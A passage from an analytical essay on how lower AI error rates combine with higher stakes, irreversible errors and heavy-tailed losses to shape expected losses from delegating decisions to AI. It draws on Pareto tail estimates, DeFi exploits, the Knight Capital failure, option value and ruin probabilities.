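| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | 2.6 to 1.01 times |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | 1.6 times |
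| Marine losses of a French insurer | about 0.9 | 1.5 times |

The cyber estimate looks the most relevant to software, but it is hard to assess from the review, which cites two studies by Eling and co-authors without describing their samples or methods. Cost overruns on information technology projects are closer to honest mistakes, and Chen and Wang report that these can also have a tail index of 1 or less. They chose heavy-tailed cases to show that infinite-mean models have practical uses, so their list doesn't indicate how common such tails are among all kinds of loss.

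Even in these cases, the infinite mean is a property of the model. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fitted the data better overall, but that nobody can be sure any real dataset came from one. Chen and Wang defend the models because they fit well, and warn that imposing an upper bound on losses can give varying or misleading results. Cirillo and Taleb argue, in effect, that a bound exists because a bank cannot lose more than it has. For decisions delegated to AI, a model with an upper bound is more useful because delegation changes that bound.

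### The exponent for decentralised finance

Decentralised finance replaces banks and exchanges with programs on a blockchain, and a flaw in one of these programs can let an attacker drain its funds within minutes. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied 601 technical exploits that emergency measures might have contained, with losses totalling $9.6 billion. They report that the losses follow a power law (the family that includes the Pareto distribution) with an exponent of about 1.33, and that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the total.

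Elem and Talmon don't specify whether the exponent belongs to the survival function or to the probability density, which falls faster by one power. If it belongs to the survival function, the tail index is 1.33 and the mean is finite. If it belongs to the density, the tail index is only 0.33 and the mean is infinite. In the earlier example, raising the ceiling from $1 million to $1 billion would increase the average loss by about 7% at an index of 1.33 and about a hundredfold at 0.33.

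The share of the total that comes from the largest losses gives a rough check on the tail index. With an index of 1.33, the largest 50 of 601 losses would make up about 54% of the total, well short of the reported 80%. With an index of 0.33 and no ceiling on losses, they would make up nearly all of it. Neither value fits well, since a share of 80% corresponds to an index of about 1.1, but a lower index could fit if the largest losses had a ceiling.

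The paper's statistical test also points to a poor fit. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the fitted model, which here was 15 percentage points. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the data had come from the model, was below 0.001. Such a low value is usually read as a rejection of the model, though Elem and Talmon treat it as confirmation of the power law. With 601 losses, a gap of about 6 points would be enough to reject the model at the 5% level.

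The tail could still be heavy even if that particular curve is rejected. A power law might fit only above some threshold, or another heavy-tailed distribution might fit better, but the paper doesn't report such a threshold or compare other distributions. Losses are concentrated whichever curve fits, and more so in the full set of 705 incidents from which the 601 come. Ten systemic failures, including the collapses of the cryptocurrency Terra and the exchange FTX, account for $61.8 billion of the $78.8 billion lost overall. Elem and Talmon have a good reason to exclude these failures, since no emergency pause could have prevented the losses. But the choice of events can change a tail estimate more than the choice of statistical method.

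A halt can limit the loss from a single flaw. In November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding bug in the trading protocol Balancer. In some older pools of funds, the period in which the team could pause trading had expired, so nobody could stop the theft. The team paused newer pools and contained the loss there. Programmers introduced the bug by mistake, but attackers chose when and how hard to exploit it, so such losses may be distributed differently from losses that errors cause on their own.

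### How concentrated are the harms from AI?

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident's severity from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The paper extends the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, to cover the three ratings together. Environmental harm was the most concentrated, at 0.46, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy. Malicious content was the least concentrated, at 0.36.

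These figures measure how unevenly the *number* of incidents is spread across severity levels, so a category can score highly because nearly all its incidents have the same low rating. They do not mean that a few disasters caused most of the environmental harm. The paper's separate measure of how far direct harm leans towards the severe end ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last. One of its two main concentration indices ranks the ten categories in exactly the reverse order. Giudici and colleagues caution that high concentration does not by itself indicate greater severity, though they suggest that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention.

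A tail index can't be estimated from ratings of this kind, because nobody knows how much worse a 5 is than a 4. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. If each step on the scale meant a doubling of the loss, the total loss from the 1,166 minor incidents would outweigh that from the ten worst by about seven to one, but if each step meant a tenfold increase, the ten worst would outweigh the minor ones by 86 to one. Finding out which group accounts for more of the loss would require measuring losses in money or some other unit that can be added up.

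### Can AI borrow a tail from elsewhere?

These findings may have little bearing on AI, because recorded AI losses are too few to fit a tail and the exponents from other fields may not transfer. Bank losses, for example, include rogue trading and legal settlements as well as honest mistakes. Société Générale lost $6 billion to fraudulent trading, while Bank of America's failures in integrating its systems, a closer parallel to AI errors, cost $225 million. AI errors may also have a different tail because many copies of one model can repeat the same mistake within minutes. Such repetition also breaks the assumption that losses are independent, and Chen and Wang note that the Hill estimator can be sensitive to dependence between successive losses.

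Even a large dataset would leave much uncertainty. Suppose a company had data on 1,000 independent AI losses and estimated a tail index of 0.9 from the 50 largest. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 1.15. If the ceiling on a single loss rose from $1 million to $1 billion, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 12 to keep expected losses from rising if the index were 0.65, but by a factor of only 1.3 if it were 1.15.

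Because AI data are scarce, Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes provisionally borrowing distributions from similar processes. An analyst modelling AI-controlled warehouse robots, for example, would start with a distribution for conventional ones and add a small probability of a failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would initially estimate the probability and heaviness of the added tail. As records accumulated, the analyst would re-estimate the model, test its fit and replace it if the fit was poor.

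The assumed shape of the tail can determine the estimated average loss. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $2,000 on average, but one failure in a thousand comes from a Pareto distribution that starts at $100,000 and is capped at $1 billion. The overall average is about $2,300 if the tail index is 1.5, $3,000 if it is 1 and $21,900 if it is 0.5. A thousand observed failures would contain about one case from the tail, which is far too few to tell these values apart. Perrier's procedure makes the assumption explicit and open to correction, but it can't provide the additional tail data needed to test it.

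Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that analysts cannot even list the possible catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems, and that people tend to infer future risks only from what has already happened. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They cite as a precedent a US government exercise in which insurers estimated their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. Scenarios can extend a loss distribution beyond the historical record, but the probabilities remain judgements. Many of the catastrophes that Carpenter and colleagues consider also involve misuse rather than honest error.

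If only the ceiling on losses changes, multiplying it by any factor multiplies the average loss by at most that factor, whatever the distribution. A company that makes harmful errors a thousand times rarer before raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore won't increase its expected loss per decision. Few companies could demonstrate such an improvement, but a smaller one is enough if the tail isn't too heavy. For example, if the smallest loss is $1,000 and the ceiling rises from $1 million to $1 billion, a tenfold reduction in harmful errors is enough when the tail index is above about 0.68. Most estimates for banks' business lines are above that figure, while those for cyber losses range from below it to above it.

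## From mistakes that can be undone to mistakes that cannot

The stakes limit the loss from an error, but many errors cause far smaller losses because someone notices and reverses them. If an AI agent pays $50,000 to the wrong supplier and the supplier returns the money, the company loses little more than a bank fee and an hour of staff time. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company loses the full $50,000. Average severity can therefore jump while the error rate and the stakes stay the same, because a company loses its means of undoing mistakes or starts delegating decisions that nobody can undo.

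### The cost of undoing a mistake

Reversibility comes in degrees. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis, gives the example of clearing a primary forest for farmland. A secondary forest may later grow back and look much like the original, though its ecology differs. An **irreversible decision** is one whose bad outcome nobody can undo at an acceptable cost or in time to matter, so a decision can be reversible for a rich company and irreversible for a poor one. If an error that nobody can undo destroys everything at stake, then

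*average severity = chance of recovery × (loss before detection + cost of repair) + chance of no recovery × stakes*

In an invented example, an agent deletes a database that would cost $2 million to recreate. The company restores it from a backup in four hours, losing $5,000 in sales each hour and spending $2,000 on the repair, so the error costs $22,000. Without a backup, the error would cost $2 million, about 90 times as much. The table also covers a backup that fails one time in twenty, and a database worth ten times as much that takes no longer to restore.

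| Average cost of a deletion | $2 million database | $20 million database |
|---|---|---|
| Backup always works | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| Backup fails 5% of the time | $120,900 | $1,020,900 |
| No backup | $2,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

With a reliable backup, severity doesn't grow with the stakes, so expected loss could fall as fast as the error rate even if Premise 3 held. The unreliable backup protects much less, since the average loss per error still rises more than eightfold when the stakes rise tenfold.

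The speed of a repair matters as well as its cost. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space habitats, whether an interrupted service becomes catastrophic depends on how long the reserves last compared with the repair. An online shop can survive four hours without its database, but a surgeon mid-operation may not be able to wait that long for a patient's records. The paper warns that treating the two times as independent can be misleading, because a single cause, such as contamination, can both shorten the reserves and lengthen the repair. A company has a similar problem if its agent can delete the backup along with the database.

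Srivastava and Sah's model has no separate factor for recovery, so it can account for undoing harm only as a reduction in severity. They expect more automation to raise expected loss by a larger percentage where failures are irreversible, as in surgical robotics. This doesn't follow from their model, in which the percentage increase depends only on how automation changes the propagation probability. If irreversibility multiplies severity by the same factor at every level of automation, it raises the loss in dollars but leaves the percentage increase unchanged.

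### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Some errors go on causing losses until somebody stops them. For these,

*severity = loss rate × time until someone intervenes*

Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. That is about $9.8 million a minute, which Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times as "$10 million a minute". At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million.

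*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a trading failure at Knight on 1 August 2012. Knight's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician copied new software to only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so on 1 August the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another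 $3.15 billion of shares short, that is, without owning them.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the stray positions had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it. Staff then tried to fix the router while it was still trading by removing the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which set the old code running there too. The loss rate therefore probably rose during the 45 minutes, so an early halt would have saved more than the average rate implies.

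How much of Knight's loss could be reversed depended partly on the exchange's judgement. The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a financial news site. Cancelling more trades would have helped Knight at the expense of the traders who had gained from its mistake. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reports a final trading loss of $461.1 million and a further charge of $143 million for Knight's weaker brand and competitive position. Together these exceed the $500 million that Srivastava and Sah took as the most Knight could lose.

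They reached their 98% failure estimate by mistaking Knight's single loss for an average, and this error also affects their advice. They calculate that better testing, with trial releases and a way to roll back, could have lowered the failure probability from 98% to 10% and the expected loss by 90%. But if the probability was really 1%, then 10% would have been an increase, and their other figures imply an expected loss of only $4.5 million per deployment. They also estimate that a five-minute halt and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss by 83%. That percentage doesn't depend on the failure probability, but it does depend on their assumption that these controls would lower the propagation probability from 90% to 15%.

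A faster system needs faster intervention because it can lose more money before people stop it. If it works ten times as fast as the old one and people take just as long to stop it, it can lose ten times as much in each failure. Failures would then have to become ten times rarer just to keep the expected loss constant.

### The value of waiting

An irreversible choice also forfeits whatever the decision-maker would have learned by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics. The usual example in that field is a forest that a developer could clear now or later.

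The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose a company could save $10,000 in storage this year and $100,000 in later years by deleting an old archive. The archive has a 20% chance of turning out to be worth $400,000, perhaps as evidence in a lawsuit, and is otherwise worthless. The company will know which within a year. Deleting the archive now saves $110,000, which is more than the $80,000 that keeping it for good is worth on average. Waiting a year and then deleting the archive only if it is worthless is better still, worth 0.2 × $400,000 + 0.8 × $100,000, or $160,000, on average. Deleting now therefore costs the company an average of $50,000 compared with waiting.

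If an agent deleted this archive by mistake, the company would lose $50,000, but an accountant who valued the archive at $80,000 would conclude that the company had gained $30,000. Severity estimates based only on an asset's current expected value can therefore be too low or even have the wrong sign.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value in general as the average payoff from making the best choice after learning the facts, minus the average payoff from the choice that looks best beforehand. In the example it is $160,000 − $100,000 = $60,000, and the company gives up $10,000 of this year's savings to get it. Option value is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

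Waiting helps only if it brings new information. Without any, the company in the example would lose $10,000 by delaying. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument also depends on information arriving over time whether or not anyone acts. This makes the argument harder to apply to AI, because companies learn much about a system's errors by using it. A company that delegates nothing may learn little, so the argument supports starting with decisions it can undo more than it supports refusing to start.

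Economists disagree about how widely the case for caution applies. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that uncertainty and irreversibility favour flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognise, but finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Estimates of the effect's size also vary. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about water quality at an Iowa lake, the cost of committing early was more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part.

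### When a loss ends the process

Ruin is a loss that ends the process, such as a company's bankruptcy or a person's death. A company can make up for an ordinary loss with later profits, but after ruin there are none. Knight's trading losses pushed it "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

If *p*ₙ is the probability of ruin in year *n* for a company that has survived until then, its chance of surviving *N* years is

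*(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)*

As long as ruin isn't certain in any single year, this product stays above zero for ever only if the yearly probabilities have a finite sum. Because 1 − *p* is never more than e^(−*p*), the chance of survival is never more than e^(−sum of the probabilities), which falls towards zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the yearly probabilities eventually drop below one half. From then on, 1 − *p* is at least e^(−2*p*), so the product of the remaining factors can't fall to zero. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) gives the equivalent condition for continuous time, in which survival falls to zero only if the accumulated hazard is infinite.

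Three companies that each start with a 1% risk of ruin can have very different prospects.

| Yearly risk of ruin | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every year | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1% divided by the year number | 94.9% | 92.8% | 0 |

The halving risks add up to 2%, so the second company faces about as much danger over its entire future as the first does in two years. *Survival Strategies* (2008) uses this kind of comparison, converting an endless series of shrinking risks into a finite number of "years at risk". The third company's risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on. Their sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the company's chance of survival would take about 10³⁰ years to fall to one half. The size of the sum over any period that matters to a company is therefore more important than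 whether the infinite sum converges.

The condition is still useful for judging safety improvements that slow down. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) found that the eventual probability of war stays below 1 if the yearly risk falls by a constant proportion, but goes to 1 if that proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate. For example, a 1% risk that falls by 50% in the first year, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third and so on levels off at about 0.29%. Stanford professor Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding war for a century would be about 74% at 0.3% a year and 5% at 3% a year.

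The yearly risk from AI depends on how many potentially ruinous decisions people delegate and how often the system gets them wrong. If a company delegates 1,000 such decisions in the first year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining it, its risk of ruin that year is about 1%. If the number of decisions then doubles every year while the error rate halves, the break-even condition holds again and the risk stays at about 1% a year. After ten years errors are 1,024 times rarer, but the company has had about a 10% chance of going bankrupt along the way. A company can bear a constant expected loss indefinitely if its income covers the loss, but at a constant risk of ruin its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero.

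Small differences in growth also matter over long periods. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a civilization has an even chance of surviving 600 years if its yearly risk stays constant, but only about 190 years if its exposure grows by 1% a year. Delegation could raise the risk by less than this, however. If most failures come from faults shared by all copies of a system, doubling the number of decisions may not double the number of independent ways to fail.

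### Is expected value still the right measure?

Maximizing expected value can lead to a choice that almost certainly ends in ruin. Suppose a company with $10 million can let an AI system run a strategy that each year has a 90% chance of increasing the company's wealth by half and a 10% chance of bankrupting it. The alternative is a safe return of 10% a year. After 20 years, the risky strategy yields $4 billion on average and the safe one $67 million. But there is an 88% chance that the risky strategy will have bankrupted the company by then. Its average is high only because the company has $33 billion in the other 12% of cases. Each additional year of the strategy raises the average but also makes bankruptcy more likely.

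Defenders of expected value can reply that many of its apparent failures come from incomplete calculations. Suppose delegation earns a company $300,000 a year but adds a 1% yearly risk of ruin. If the company counts only its $20 million of assets, the expected loss is $200,000 a year and delegation seems worthwhile. If ruin would also forfeit future profits worth $30 million today, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and delegation loses money. The second calculation still uses expected value but counts the full loss. The same reply applies to option value, because the OECD chapter's rule for waiting also compares expected values.

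This reply doesn't work for the 20-year example, which already counts the whole future. There, a defender would have to measure outcomes by how much they benefit the owners, who gain less from the thirtieth billion than from the first million. This approach, expected *utility*, can favour the safe strategy, but it requires a judgement about how bad ruin is. If the benefit rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption, losing everything is infinitely bad and no gain could justify even the smallest risk of it. Nobody behaves that way, and a company could not trade without accepting some risk of bankruptcy.

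How much a ruinous mistake matters also depends on who bears the loss. A bankruptcy ends one company, but for an insurer with thousands of independent clients it is an ordinary claim, and the average loss is a good guide to what the insurer will pay. The average stops being a good guide if the clients all rely on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once. People also make ruinous mistakes, so the risk of delegating to AI has to be compared with the risk of leaving decisions to staff. If staff would bankrupt the company with a probability of 2% a year and the AI system with a probability of 1%, delegation improves the company's chance of surviving a decade from 82% to 90%.

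### Making decisions recoverable

Companies can often make errors reversible, which is the most practical objection to worrying about irreversible ones. They can keep backups, hold payments for a day, or carry out a large action in stages. If a company releases $10 million of refunds in batches of 1% and checks each batch before sending the next, a mistake that affects every refund costs at most $100,000. Developers of AI agents already treat reversible actions differently. The coding agent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* can edit files in its project without a safety check, since users can review the changes through version control. A separate model screens riskier actions and is meant to block irreversible deletions that the user did not clearly request.

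These measures need testing like any other part of the system. Knight installed its software in stages, but nobody noticed that one server had been missed, and removing the new software increased the losses. The company had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a disaster recovery test, because one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened.

Extra copies help only against failures that don't affect all of them. If each copy of some data has an independent 10% chance of failing in a year and the company replaces failed copies every year, one copy has a 35% chance of lasting a decade and a set of three has a 99% chance. Adding another copy every year would give the data a 99.9% chance of surviving for ever. But *Survival Strategies* points out that any constant probability of destroying everything at once would defeat this strategy. An agent with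 permission to delete all the copies could create such a risk.

Delays and stages also work only if errors show up in time. A wrong refund may be obvious within a day, but a bad rule for approving mortgages may take years to produce defaults. Delay can itself do irreversible harm, as the OECD chapter notes about climate policy, where damage accumulates while governments wait for better evidence. Some outcomes can't be remedied at all, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose or the disclosure of a trade secret to competitors.

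For decisions like these, a company can lower the stakes, leave the decision to people if they err less often, or demand much stronger evidence that the system is safe. Such evidence is hard to get. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers a target of 99% survival over a century, which allows a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 a year, and warns that a successful decade-long trial can't show that the target has been met. By the standard calculation, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

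When errors become rarer, companies have less reason to pay for ways to undo them. Suppose the company with the $2 million database has a 5% yearly chance of an accidental deletion and can buy a reliable backup for $15,000 a year. The backup is clearly worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss from deletions from $100,000 a year to $1,100. A better system then cuts the chance of a deletion to 0.5%. Without the backup, the expected loss would now be $10,000 a year, which is less than the backup's price, so a company that minimises its average costs cancels the backup. Its total costs fall, but its expected loss from deletions is about nine times as high as before, even though deletions are ten times rarer and the database is worth no more.

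## How lower error rates change what people delegate

When deletions become rare, a company may cancel its backups, which weakens a safeguard but doesn't change the decisions its system makes. The company may also give the system decisions with higher stakes, as premise 2 of the numbered argument claims, much as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes. A simple model shows why even a company that weighs its costs carefully would do this, and how far the stakes would rise.

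### The delegation threshold

Suppose that delegating a decision to an AI system saves *c* dollars of staff time. The system makes a harmful error with probability *p*, and a member of staff would make one with probability *q*. Both rates count only errors that nobody catches, and any such error destroys everything at stake. If the stakes are *s*, delegating adds (*p* − *q*) × *s* to the expected loss. When the system errs more often than staff do, delegation therefore pays as long as

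*s < c / (p − q)*

The right-hand side is the **delegation threshold**, the highest stakes at which the company prefers to hand the decision to the system. If the system errs no more often than staff, there is no threshold, and the company gains by delegating every decision.

Suppose delegating a decision saves $50 and staff err on 0.1% of decisions. If the AI system errs on 0.6%, the threshold is $10,000. If its error rate falls to 0.15%, the threshold rises to $100,000. Errors are then four times rarer but the threshold is ten times higher, so premise 3 holds for the largest decision the company delegates. The expected loss on that decision rises from $60 to $150.

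But staff would have lost an average of $10 on the smaller decision and $100 on the larger one, so the excess loss is $50 in both cases. At the threshold, the excess loss always equals the saving, because the company stops delegating at the point where the added loss cancels out what it saves. Similarly, at the cheapest level of automation in Srivastava and Sah's cost model, the cost saved by automating slightly more equals the expected loss this would add.

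The threshold rises faster than errors fall only because people make mistakes too. If staff never erred, the threshold would be *c*/*p*, so halving the system's error rate would exactly double it and the break-even condition would hold. When staff do err, a 1% relative fall in the system's error rate raises the threshold by about *p*/(*p* − *q*) percent, which is 1.2% when the system errs on 0.6% of decisions and 3% when it errs on 0.15%. The same percentage improvement therefore raises the threshold most when the system's error rate is only slightly above that of staff.

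The result also depends on how the saving changes with the stakes. Larger decisions often take more expensive staff time. If the saving grows with the square root of the stakes, and is still $50 on a $10,000 decision, the same improvement raises the threshold from $10,000 to $1 million. If the saving is a fixed percentage of the stakes, there is no threshold, and the company delegates nothing until that percentage exceeds *p* − *q*, then delegates everything.

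### Why excess loss rises and then falls

The threshold describes only the largest delegated decision. The total loss also depends on how many decisions of each size the company makes. Suppose it makes 10,000 a year, with stakes spread evenly between zero and $100,000. As before, delegating saves $50 per decision, and staff err on 0.1% of the decisions they make. If staff made all 10,000, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year.

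| AI error rate | Decisions delegated | Saving | Losses from AI decisions | Losses from all decisions | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 100 | $5,000 | $2,550 | $502,500 | $2,500 |
| 0.6% | 1,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $525,000 | $25,000 |
| 0.2% | 5,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $625,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.15% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.12% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |
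| 0.1% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | −$250,000 |

As the error rate falls from 5.1% to 0.15%, excess loss grows a hundredfold. It then shrinks to zero as the system catches up with staff, and becomes negative once the system outperforms them.

With other mixes of decisions, excess loss also rises and then falls as the system's error rate drops. It is zero when the system is so unreliable that the company delegates nothing, and zero again when the system errs exactly as often as staff, because each of its errors then replaces a human one. Between these points it is positive. If the decisions come in distinct sizes, excess loss may rise and fall several times, since it jumps whenever the delegation threshold passes a large group of decisions.

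Excess loss can peak early as the error rate falls. Suppose stakes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index of 1, so that there are many small decisions and few large ones. Excess loss then peaks at an error rate of about 1.9%, when the threshold is only about $2,700, and falls with every later improvement.

In this case, premise 3 can also hold at the threshold but fail on average. As the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.15%, the threshold rises tenfold, but the average stakes of delegated decisions rise only from about $2,560 to $4,650. The expected loss per delegated decision therefore falls from about $15 to $7. With evenly spread stakes, it would have risen from $30 to $75. A record of the largest decisions people delegate is thus poor evidence for premise 3 without a record of the ordinary ones.

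### Losses that AI causes and losses that it replaces

A record of AI incidents alone would include all the losses from AI decisions, which reach $750,000 a year in the table. Staff would have lost $500,000 on the same decisions, so only $250,000 of the loss is new. When the system performs as well as staff, its decisions still lose $500,000 a year, but the company is no worse off than if staff had made them.

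Losses attributed to AI can even grow while total losses fall. Suppose an AI system errs half as often as a company's staff, but the company hands decisions over gradually because its customers are wary. When the system handles a fifth of the total stakes, its errors cost $50,000 a year and staff errors cost $400,000. When it handles everything, its errors cost $250,000. AI losses have grown fivefold, while total losses have fallen from $450,000 to $250,000. If the company had stopped at one fifth because AI losses were growing, it would have lost an extra $200,000 a year, as well as the staff time it could have saved.

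The strongest reply to the numbered argument is that its premises and conclusion are all true, but the conclusion isn't bad news. Expected loss per AI decision can rise because AI systems are taking over decisions that were always dangerous, and on which people were losing more than the AI systems do. If the decisions concern drug doses instead of money, limiting delegation to keep AI losses down could kill patients.

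The reply still applies where excess loss is positive, because larger benefits may justify larger losses. Each delegated decision in the model saves $50 and adds at most $50 to the expected loss, so total excess loss cannot exceed the total saving. As the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.15%, excess loss grows by $225,000 a year but the saving grows by $450,000, so the company's net gain rises from $25,000 to $250,000. Every improvement in accuracy raises the net gain, since the company could keep delegating the same decisions and lose less on them. A company that judged systems only by excess loss would rate a useless system as highly as one that matched its staff.

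The comparison with staff doesn't apply to decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. For example, an agent might negotiate thousands of small contracts that a company would have left alone. Staff would have lost nothing on these contracts, so everything the agent loses through its errors is excess loss, even if it is as accurate as a person. The contracts may still be worth having despite those losses.

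The model also assumes that whoever delegates bears the whole loss and knows both error rates. Neither is safe to assume.

### When the delegator's own loss is capped

A company can't lose more than it owns, so its customers or the public bear any further losses. Suppose a contractor with $1 million in assets maintains software for a power grid and saves $50 by delegating a decision to an AI system. For any decision with stakes above $1 million, delegating raises the contractor's own expected loss by (*p* − *q*) × $1 million, however large the stakes are. Once *p* − *q* falls below 0.005%, that increase is less than the $50 saved, and the contractor gains by delegating every decision.

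A small drop in the system's error rate can abruptly remove the limit on what the contractor delegates. If staff err on 0.1% of decisions and the system on 0.106%, the threshold above which the contractor stops delegating is about $833,000. If the system's error rate falls to 0.104%, there is no threshold. The contractor would then delegate even a decision with $10 billion at stake, which adds $400,000 to the expected loss. It would do so because it saves $50 and bears only $40 of the added loss, while other people bear the rest. The added loss is 8,000 times the saving, so the result that excess loss can't exceed the saving no longer holds.

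Whoever stands to lose the $10 billion has good reason to prevent this. The grid's owner could forbid the delegation in its contract or require the contractor to carry insurance, and an insurer that understood the risk would charge far more than $50. These measures work only if the owner or the insurer knows what the contractor has delegated.

The dangerous period can be short, because excess loss disappears once the system matches staff. If the system's error rate halves every year, it falls from 0.105% to the staff rate of 0.1% in less than four weeks. But nobody could be confident of when that happened, because telling those two rates apart at 95% confidence would take about three million decisions by the system and as many by staff. The period is also much longer for people with less to lose. With a cap of $10,000 and the same $50 saving, someone would delegate everything once the system's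 error rate fell below 0.6%, and the system would then need more than two and a half years to match staff.

### Workers who bear less of the loss than their employer

An employee who makes an expensive mistake may lose a bonus or a job, while the employer bears the rest of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models such an employee, who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system unchecked, or pass it on, check the result and redo the work if an error turns up. Unchecked delegation is better for the worker than doing the task by hand when the effort saved exceeds the worker's own stakes multiplied by *p* − *q*, which is the delegation threshold rearranged.

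In Huang and colleagues' main example, which uses invented units, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI system on 65%. The worker has 14 units at stake between success and failure, so delegating unchecked loses the worker 1.4 units on average and is worthwhile if doing the task by hand would take more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer has 26 units at stake, so it loses 2.6 units on average, and it counts each unit of the worker's effort as only 0.3 units. It would therefore gain from unchecked delegation only if the task took more than about 8.7 units of effort, and no task in the example takes more than 5. Every worker who delegates unchecked harms the employer, even though the worker has misjudged nothing. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

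A more reliable AI system can lead to more failed tasks. Suppose the system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The level of effort at which unchecked delegation becomes worthwhile falls from 1.4 units to 0.7. Workers between those levels who are poor at spotting AI errors now stop doing the task by hand, and their failure rate rises from 25% to 30%. For workers who were already delegating without checking, the failure rate falls from 35% to 30%. The employer's overall result depends on how many workers are in each group.

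A worker who becomes somewhat better at spotting errors may also start to delegate tasks and check the results, even though the employer would still be better off if the worker did them by hand. The switch is sudden because each worker in the model gains most by delegating either every task or none, so a small change in ability can reverse the choice. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch is more gradual, but over-delegation remains.

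They also examine how an employer could reduce harmful delegation. Paying workers to check, when the employer can observe the checking, makes it less common. Giving workers a larger share of the gain from success helps with some workers and backfires with others, partly because the employer keeps less of the gain.

The evidence so far is theoretical, though Huang and colleagues show how one might fit the model to data from a diagnostic experiment, using one clinician as an example. Their figures imply that the clinician matched the experts' labels on 17 of 38 cases when working alone and on 15 with AI help, and took about a third less time with the help. The two-case difference could easily be chance.

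### Delegating without knowing where the system fails

A company that misjudges the system's error rate will set the wrong threshold. If it believes the system errs on 0.1% of decisions, the same rate as its staff, it will delegate everything. If the true rate is 0.15%, delegating a decision with $1 million at stake saves $50 but adds $500 to the expected loss. In Huang and colleagues' model, overestimating the system also increases over-delegation, while underestimating it leads more workers to do the task by hand and miss some of the gains.

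Such misjudgements are likely if a system does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points on a line. The system has the right answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in the gaps between them. Its expected squared error is largest in the middle of wide gaps.

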